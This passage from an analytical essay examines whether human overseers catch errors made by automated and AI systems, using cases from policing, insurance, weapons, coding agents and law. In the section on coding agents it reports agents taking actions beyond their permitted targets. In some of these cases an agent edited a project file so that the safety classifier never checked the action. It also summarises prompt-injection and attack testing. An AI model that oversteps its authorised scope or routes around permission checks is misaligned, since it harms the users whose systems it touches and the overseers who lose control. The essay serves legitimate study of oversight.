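The true difference in danger may be larger, because women in the higher categories also get more protection. But a lower rating evidently did not mean that a woman was safe, and the officer's judgement was supposed to matter most in those cases.

The 95% figure does not measure whether officers exercised that judgement. An officer who has interviewed a woman may know things the questionnaire leaves out, such as how frightened she is or what she was reluctant to say, and could use them to correct the software. To find out whether officers do this, Spain would need to compare the cases they changed with similar ones they left alone. In 2025, the government introduced a revised version of VioGén without the lowest category, so every woman now gets at least a "low" rating. This guarantees some follow-up even if an officer does not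 notice that a rating is too low.

### When people do disagree

Frequent overrides are not necessarily a good sign. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and reviewed the evidence on how officials use advice from algorithms. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people were held in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In the formula above, a large $f$ can raise the override rate without preventing any of the machine's errors.

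Police in London erred in the other direction, judging matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. The officers did review the matches, but they were poor at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

The best counterexample Green cites comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers see a computed risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In a 2020 study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The workers could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. Their review was more than a formality, though they did not catch every error.

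### 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for some claims. Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

In March 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Cigna's doctors were signing off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 3,000 per working day. A former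 Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to process 50 claims.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay because the test was "not medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

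Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On its website, Cigna said the process covered about 50 tests and procedures and that it automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked this way. It said its medical directors did review claims whose codes did not match. Cigna also said it denied nobody care, since patients had already received the treatment. Doctors could appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code. According to Cigna, the software only matched codes and used no algorithms or artificial intelligence.

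RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* defended the general practice. Many insurers, including the public Medicare programme, have rules about which diagnoses justify which tests, and ProPublica had not shown which diagnosis codes van Terheyden's doctor submitted. If a code isn't on the list of accepted diagnoses for a test, a doctor who applies the list will reach the same result as the software, however long the review takes.

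This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it does not show that the doctor's review adds anything. A doctor would be useful where the code is wrong or the patient is an exception to the rule, but finding such cases requires information that the software did not use, and nobody can look for it in 1.2 seconds. The 94% figure is not a rebuttal either, because it counts the claims Cigna paid without involving a doctor and does not measure how many of the denials were right.

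Appeals give only limited information about wrong denials. A Cigna document found by ProPublica estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if every appeal succeeded, appeals would reveal errors in only one denial in 20. A congressional committee that questioned Cigna pointed to its Medicare Advantage plans. ProPublica reported that patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance and won about 80% of those appeals, so about 16% of the refusals were overturned. Those refusals went through a different process, so the figure can't be applied to PxDx, but it shows that many decisions can be wrong even when few are appealed.

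Several patients sued Cigna, whose plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its PxDx algorithm complied because doctors used it to deny the claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plain wording of the plans rules out letting software decide while a doctor merely pushes the button. It also considered the allegation that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim and so could not oversee the algorithm.

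At that stage, the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so it made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. It found that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. The trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

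### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode, an operator "in the loop" must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches by itself unless an operator "on the loop" vetoes the launch, often with only seconds to do so.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado as it returned to base. Based on how the aircraft was flying, the software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's electronic identification system was apparently not working, and some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked a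 wider picture of the air traffic.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If the Tornado had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the aircraft would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it, but they could not have known this from their screen.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how the system had falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, which was enough for the battery to fire because it was in automatic mode. The officer had not intended to order a launch and did not understand that readying the launchers would remove the last obstacle to one.

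In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But in Iraq, the batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

A hypothetical error rate shows why this mattered. Suppose the software mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and correctly identifies every real missile. In Iraq, it would have reported about four false missiles and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile reports would have been wrong. If the enemy had fired 1,000 missiles, only about 0.4% would have been wrong. Operators who had learned to trust the software in exercises with many enemy missiles would have trusted it far too much in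 Iraq.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the accidents for the US Army, agreed that operators had trusted the system uncritically, but warned against simply putting a person back in control. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that crews had practised routine drills and lacked the expertise to judge when the software was wrong. An operator who can't tell an aircraft from a missile any better than the software will either approve what it reports or veto at random, and vetoing the interception of a real missile can also kill people.

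### Allegations about Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war, and that the army used its output to choose people to bomb, often in their homes.

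One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said they mainly checked whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women. They also said the army had approved the system after a manual check of several hundred cases found it was right about 90% of the time.

If these accounts are accurate, the check could catch only one type of error, which was marking a woman as a target. It would not stop an attack on a male civilian who had a name similar to a militant's or a phone that had belonged to one. If the system wrongly marked one in ten of 37,000 people, the check would miss all the men among those 3,700. The officers would have needed to examine the underlying intelligence to catch those errors, and 20 seconds is very little time for that.

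The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The magazines' sources gave detailed and similar accounts but were anonymous, and the army has not released records that would show how long analysts spent on each target or how many they rejected. The public therefore can't establish whether the reviews took place as the army described.

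### The school in Minab

During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

How the school became a target is less clear. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played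 in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so it is not publicly known whether AI contributed to the deaths.

The pace of the strikes does not show how much time anyone spent on the school. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time, and they may have prepared some of them long before the war.

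The alleged causes would also call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, the mistake could have happened without any AI, and a person who checked the target against the same old records would probably have approved it. A recent satellite image might have revealed the error. If someone did warn that the building was a school, then a person noticed the error in time, but the warning did not stop the strike. To establish a third possibility, over-reliance on AI, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what other evidence the officers had, and whether they looked at it.

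## Developers asked to approve the actions of AI agents

Software developers who use AI agents may get dozens of approval requests within a single task. In these agents, a language model plans a series of actions and carries them out through other software. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon Web Services, contrasts agents with earlier generative AI, whose output people read before deciding what to do with it. An agent can change files, databases and servers directly.

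In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Fixing one bug may take a search through the code, several edits, a package installation and a few rounds of tests. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code prompts the developer for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Because the prompts are for individual actions rather than whole tasks, a developer can face hundreds of them in a day.

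A permission prompt shows the developer a proposed action, such as the text of a command, and waits for them to approve or reject it. This puts the developer in the loop, but the text may leave out what they need to know. For example, a command that cancels a computing job may identify the job only by its number, which doesn't show whether the job belongs to a colleague.

Harmful actions can also look like ordinary attempts to finish the task. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

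### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

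Only 143 testers rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", a second language model that reviews actions in the developer's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected only six that it allowed. These figures imply the following breakdown:

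| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier reduced the rate at which dangerous commands got through by a factor of about nine. That is close to the tenfold reduction process engineers normally credit to an operator who responds to a well-designed alarm. The testers reduced the rate by a factor of only about 1.2.

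The testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, instead of six. Perhaps the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognise.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the decline fits what psychologists have found about people who watch for rare events.

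The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no project of their own to protect, whereas a developer would lose something if an agent deleted the company's database, and would know better which commands were normal for the project. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous. In real work, dangerous commands may be less obvious and much rarer than one per session.

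Anthropic was also measuring its own product, on the kind of command the classifier is meant to block. The comparison leaves out how many safe commands each reviewer would have stopped, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company has a commercial interest too, because agents that don't wait for approval get more done. Even so, real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

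### Approvals in ordinary use

Developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But when the agent presents a plan for approval, developers reject it 39% of the time, so they are willing to refuse. They are well placed to judge a plan because it describes how the agent intends to pursue their own goal. Some rejections may only mean that the developer prefers another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

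Many developers also turn off some of the prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had set rules that let certain commands run without approval. Some of these rules covered anything run through the programming language Python, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. A company that relies on its developers' approval would therefore first need to check whether they still get the prompts.

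Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how severe the harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

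Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the comparison could reverse if the safety systems flag one mode more readily. If they flagged one manual session in 1,000 but one auto-mode session in 300, the flagged sessions would include 63 harmful ones per million manual sessions and 80 per million auto-mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where mistakes may be more likely to do serious damage.

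### Does approving agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build agents makes people worse at overseeing them, which they describe as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging each of the agent's actions, following its plan and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces more material than the person can read and keeps requesting approval. Eventually, the person approves requests without paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The person also gets out of practice, like the operators Bainbridge described.

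They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate their models. A tired person may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If the company counts the approval as a success, training can favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are correct.

The experiment with the testers supports the claim about fatigue, at least within a session, but it does not test whether developers lose skills over months. For evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other uses of automation and on developers' own accounts. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is only indirect evidence about people who approve commands. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk rather than something observed in a deployed agent.

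One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that agents act, whereas search engines only return results for a person to evaluate, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The data on settings suggest that developers do adapt, but partly by turning off the approval prompts.

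Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that agents could finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together for review. But they point out that explanations can be wrong and anchor the reader's judgement, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. They also want employers to enforce breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI.

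The 39% rejection rate for plans gives the objection some support, because developers reject plans far more often than single commands. But an agent may depart from its plan, and then approving the plan gives no protection. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

The third objection is that oversight will matter less as AI companies get better at making models do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown this will happen, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. They also argue that training on people's preferences doesn't solve the problem if those people prefer fluent and agreeable answers to ones that invite scrutiny.

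In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...*, he said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop after weeks of false ones.

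Brandwine's alternative is to make a person accountable for everything an agent does, even if nobody approves the individual steps. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record whom it acted for. If the agent causes an outage, the employee who deployed it is responsible. Accountability may make employees more careful about what they deploy, but it can't stop a harmful command once the agent is running. Amazon therefore also prohibits certain destructive actions and limits each agent's privileges.

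Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run many more agents if nobody has to approve each step. Brandwine's statement is an experienced engineer's judgement, and he gives no measurements. Anthropic's measurements agree with it, but Anthropic has the same commercial interest. On its security blog, AWS still recommends human review as the final layer for decisions that need judgement, but warns that "routing every change to a person invites consent fatigue".

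### A classifier in the developer's place

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) describes how the mode worked in April 2026. Claude Code ran file reads and edits to files inside the project without checking them. Other actions, including shell commands, went to a classifier. Its quick first stage allowed whatever looked safe, and a second stage reasoned about the rest before deciding.

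The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasoning, which could otherwise have swayed it toward approving an action. It also did not receive the results of earlier commands, which might have shown, for example, who owned a job.

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. In one request, the user says only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and the system contains similar jobs that the agent must leave alone. Across the tests, the agent attempted 142 actions beyond the permitted targets, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%).

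In 51 of those 115 cases, the agent edited a project file, so the classifier never checked the action. For instance, when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored data, it edited the file that listed the data. The classifier did check 91 of the forbidden actions and approved 64 of them, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions it checked.

Anthropic had reported that the classifier missed 17% of the real-world actions in which an agent overstepped its authority. Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict this figure, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The commands in Anthropic's later experiment were also clearly dangerous, whereas cancelling a job does harm only if it is the wrong job.

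In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on a newer version of Claude Code. Its classifier approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and 33 of 52 permitted ones (63%), a difference that could be due to chance. The numbers are small, and when the classifier judged the same 24 forbidden actions twice more, it approved 10 and then 16. The checkers in two competing products approved a larger share of forbidden actions, 78 of 84 in OpenAI's Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code.

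Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code then missed slightly more forbidden actions. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, such refusals increased the number of permitted actions it blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

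Most of the misses had a simpler cause, which was that the classifier was not given the rules. Of the 143 forbidden actions that the three agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request does not mention this limit. Similarly, nobody had told the waterworks employee what a failed sensor looks like.

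Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating its limits. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's classifier now missed 8% of forbidden actions, down from 67%, and blocked 2% of permitted ones, down from 42%. When the three agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. This gives some support to the third objection to Mitchell and colleagues, since the agents kept to limits they had been told about. But the added sentences were complete because they came from the benchmark's own answers, whereas real developers will forget some limits or not think of them.

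A developer who wrote the request knows whose files they meant and the classifier doesn't, so the developer could in principle catch an action that it would miss. However, neither team measured how well people do on these tasks, and if a prompt showed only a job number, the developer would have to look up its owner. A developer who states the limits at the start uses the same knowledge but makes one decision per task instead of dozens.

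Outside firms working with Anthropic also tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to take over the agent by putting malicious instructions in material it read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test is stronger evidence that the models resist such attacks than that the classifier stops them.

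### When control returns to the developer

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The developer must then judge the agent's next actions, perhaps hours into a task they have not been following. This is like a driver having to take over from an automated car, although the agent, unlike the car, will wait for an answer.

How often this happens depends on how many safe actions the classifier blocks. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 0.4% for ordinary use. At that rate, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 safe actions. At the 37% that Yang and colleagues measured on unclear requests, they would take about 55. A developer who has just seen many mistaken blocks has good reason to think the next suspicious action is harmless too. But a prompt that appears after hours without any may get more attention than the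 fifty-first in a row. Anthropic's experiment did not test this situation, so the 5% catch rate may not apply.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. This is compatible with the testers' poor results if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system, has time to examine the change and can check it against information that the agent did not supply. Some protections need no reviewer, such as a sandbox, which confines the agent to an isolated part of a computer, or a hard limit on what it can delete. Where such barriers are missing, a reviewer can still catch dangerous actions. The 2026 *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a human reviewer who caught an agent's malicious code that no technical barrier had stopped.

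## What organisations gain from a nominal human

An overseer who rarely stops a dangerous output can still be useful to an organisation. After an accident, the organisation can point to a person whose job was to prevent it. Some legal duties also apply only when a machine decides by itself, so an organisation can sometimes avoid them by adding a person.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that operators of automated systems can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame when a system fails, even though they had limited control over it. This can happen by accident or by intent.

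One of her examples is Three Mile Island. The operators made the accident worse, but the control panel misled them, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Another example is the Air France crash of 2009, which began when ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors. Airbus knew of the problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned the sensors' history much later, if at all.

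Elish traces part of the pattern to aviation rules. American law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. It can therefore hand over control at a very bad moment without malfunctioning, which leaves only the pilot to be found at fault. Elish credits automation with making air travel much safer and doesn't conclude that airlines should stop using it.

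Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25. Its operators had restarted the beam, but newspapers and investigators blamed the software. She points out that the operators could not have known about the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

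Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Courts have more time and evidence than reporters, so their judgments are a harder test of her idea.

### Uber and its test operator

The day after the crash in Tempe, the city's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the operator were possible. Federal investigators had not yet published anything about the software.

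The local prosecutors had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so they passed the case to another county. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. The case then went back to the local prosecutors, who charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with the victim's family and closed its test programme in Arizona.

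In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin calls the operator a "liability sponge" and attributes her television watching to the vigilance decrement. That goes too far, because she chose to stream a show, and an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. She had more control than Elish's definition allows, and she deserved some of the blame.

Uber's side of the case fits the definition better. The NTSB named the company's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing causes, but no criminal court examined either. The prosecutor gave no reasons for not charging Uber, so nobody outside her office can tell whether the operator's presence protected the company or the evidence against it would have been too weak anyway.

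### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School (2025) reported.

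McGee had plenty of time to prevent the crash. He acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). At his speed, that is about 11 seconds. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but did not warn him of them. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the collision and showed only a visual alert. The car was then about 46 metres from the SUV, and an emergency stop at 8 m/s² would have taken about 48 metres, even with no reaction time.

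The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check on the driver, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla also had evidence that the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months this driver owned it. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot.

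A Tesla commercial had described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it. He testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road, but also that he expected the car to stop for a parked car.

In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that he had overridden the cruise control with his foot, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that braking for objects outside the lane would make cars brake for nonexistent threats, which could cause other collisions. This is a good objection to one of the three proposed features, but it doesn't apply to the other two, a block on unsuitable roads and a lockout that a driver cannot reset by shifting into Park.

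Causation was the weaker part of the victims' case. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted and crashed even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. The jury had to decide whether Autopilot had made him more careless than he would otherwise have been.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). After these filings, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

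Blaming the driver has worked for Tesla before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury cleared the company after hearing that the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver's side brought that suit, whereas the victims in Key Largo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. The driver's fault could therefore reduce Tesla's share of the liability but did not weaken the victims' claim.

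### The convictions over the Santiago derailment

The Santiago case first followed Elish's pattern and then departed from it. In 2015, the investigating judge closed the inquiry with the driver as the only suspect, but a higher court had it reopened the next year. At the trial, the public prosecutor dropped the charges against Andrés Cortabitarte, the former head of operating safety at the track company, Adif. The case against him continued because Spanish law lets victims bring criminal charges alongside the prosecutor, and the victims' lawyers did not drop theirs.

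In July 2024, the court convicted both men of homicide through gross professional negligence and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. It found that the driver had not paid attention, and that Cortabitarte had failed to ensure a proper assessment of the danger at the curve. Appeals went to the provincial court in A Coruña.

Engineers had recorded the curve as a risk "exported to the driver". The trial court did not accept that those who exported the risk were no longer responsible for it. But getting that judgment took 11 years and a group of determined victims. In Arizona, a prosecutor's decision ended the criminal case against Uber, although the victim's family could still seek compensation.

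### Does naming a person secure accountability?

Supporters of human oversight often argue that somebody has to answer for what a machine does. They say that a named person, unlike a machine, can be punished, and that the prospect of blame will make that person careful enough to prevent harm. The argument also depends on everyone else remaining as responsible as before when one person is named.

Elish agrees that only humans can be held to account in a way that serves justice. But the engineers who designed the system and the managers who bought it are human too, so this is no reason to hold the operator in particular to account. And if Sterz and colleagues are right, a nominal operator may not be morally responsible for preventing the harm.

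A clear record of who approved an output doesn't show who shaped it. Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. If a person contributes at many points, outsiders can follow more of the process, but they find it harder to separate the person's share from the machine's. If the person only clicks "approve", the record has a name and a time, even though that person may have had almost no influence on the result.

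Experimental evidence supports the idea that accountability makes people careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation-bias errors than those who did not expect to justify anything.

In a real workplace, however, people may have to justify only their disagreements with the machine. That made accepting a wrong profile the safer choice for the clerks in Poland's job centres. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers who use risk scores. They get the blame for ignoring the data if they override a score and a tragedy follows, but they also get the blame for the bias if they follow a biased score.

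A human overseer's care helps only if they can act on it. Even the most careful operator could not have prevented the first Therac-25 overdose in Tyler.

The assumption that everyone else stays as responsible as before is the most doubtful, because blame can reduce what a company pays. Htin uses the Learned Hand formula, a test from American negligence law. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of the harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

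$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a safeguard costs a carmaker $40 million and would prevent accidents that cause $100 million in losses. By the formula, leaving it out is negligent. But if the carmaker has to pay only 33% of those losses because drivers bear the rest of the fault, the safeguard saves it only $33 million, and leaving it out is $7 million cheaper.

In the Key Largo case, punitive damages removed this discount. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Since that is 33% of the losses, the jury must have put the whole at about $129 million. How much of it Tesla ends up paying depends on the appeal:

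| Possible outcome | Tesla pays | Compared with the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $243 million | 188% |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's compensatory share, as the three states ask if liability stands | $170 million | 132% |
| Punitive damages fall to the same amount as that share, one of Tesla's fallback requests | $85 million | 66% |
| No punitive damages | $43 million | 33% |
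| Tesla is not liable | Nothing | 0% |

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that a jury cannot call the driver primarily responsible and then impose $200 million on the company as punishment. Tesla cites a Florida appeals court that rejected punitive damages in 2025 over another Autopilot crash, on a record Tesla calls materially identical. The objection has some weight as an argument about punishment, since punitive damages require much worse conduct than ordinary negligence. But a company that pays for a third of the harm and is sued over only some of its accidents has too little incentive to prevent them.

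Naming a person does more for accountability if that person could have changed the system. Cortabitarte's job, for example, gave him influence over whether anyone assessed the curve. Amazon's rule that employees answer for the agents they deploy is similar, because those employees decide before an agent starts what it may do.

### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

Involving a person in a decision can also change which law applies. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Unless the authorising law sets its own safeguards, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, state their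 view and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and an employee clicks "confirm". If the click counts as human involvement, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 does not apply. The customer has no right under that article to have a person reconsider the refusal.

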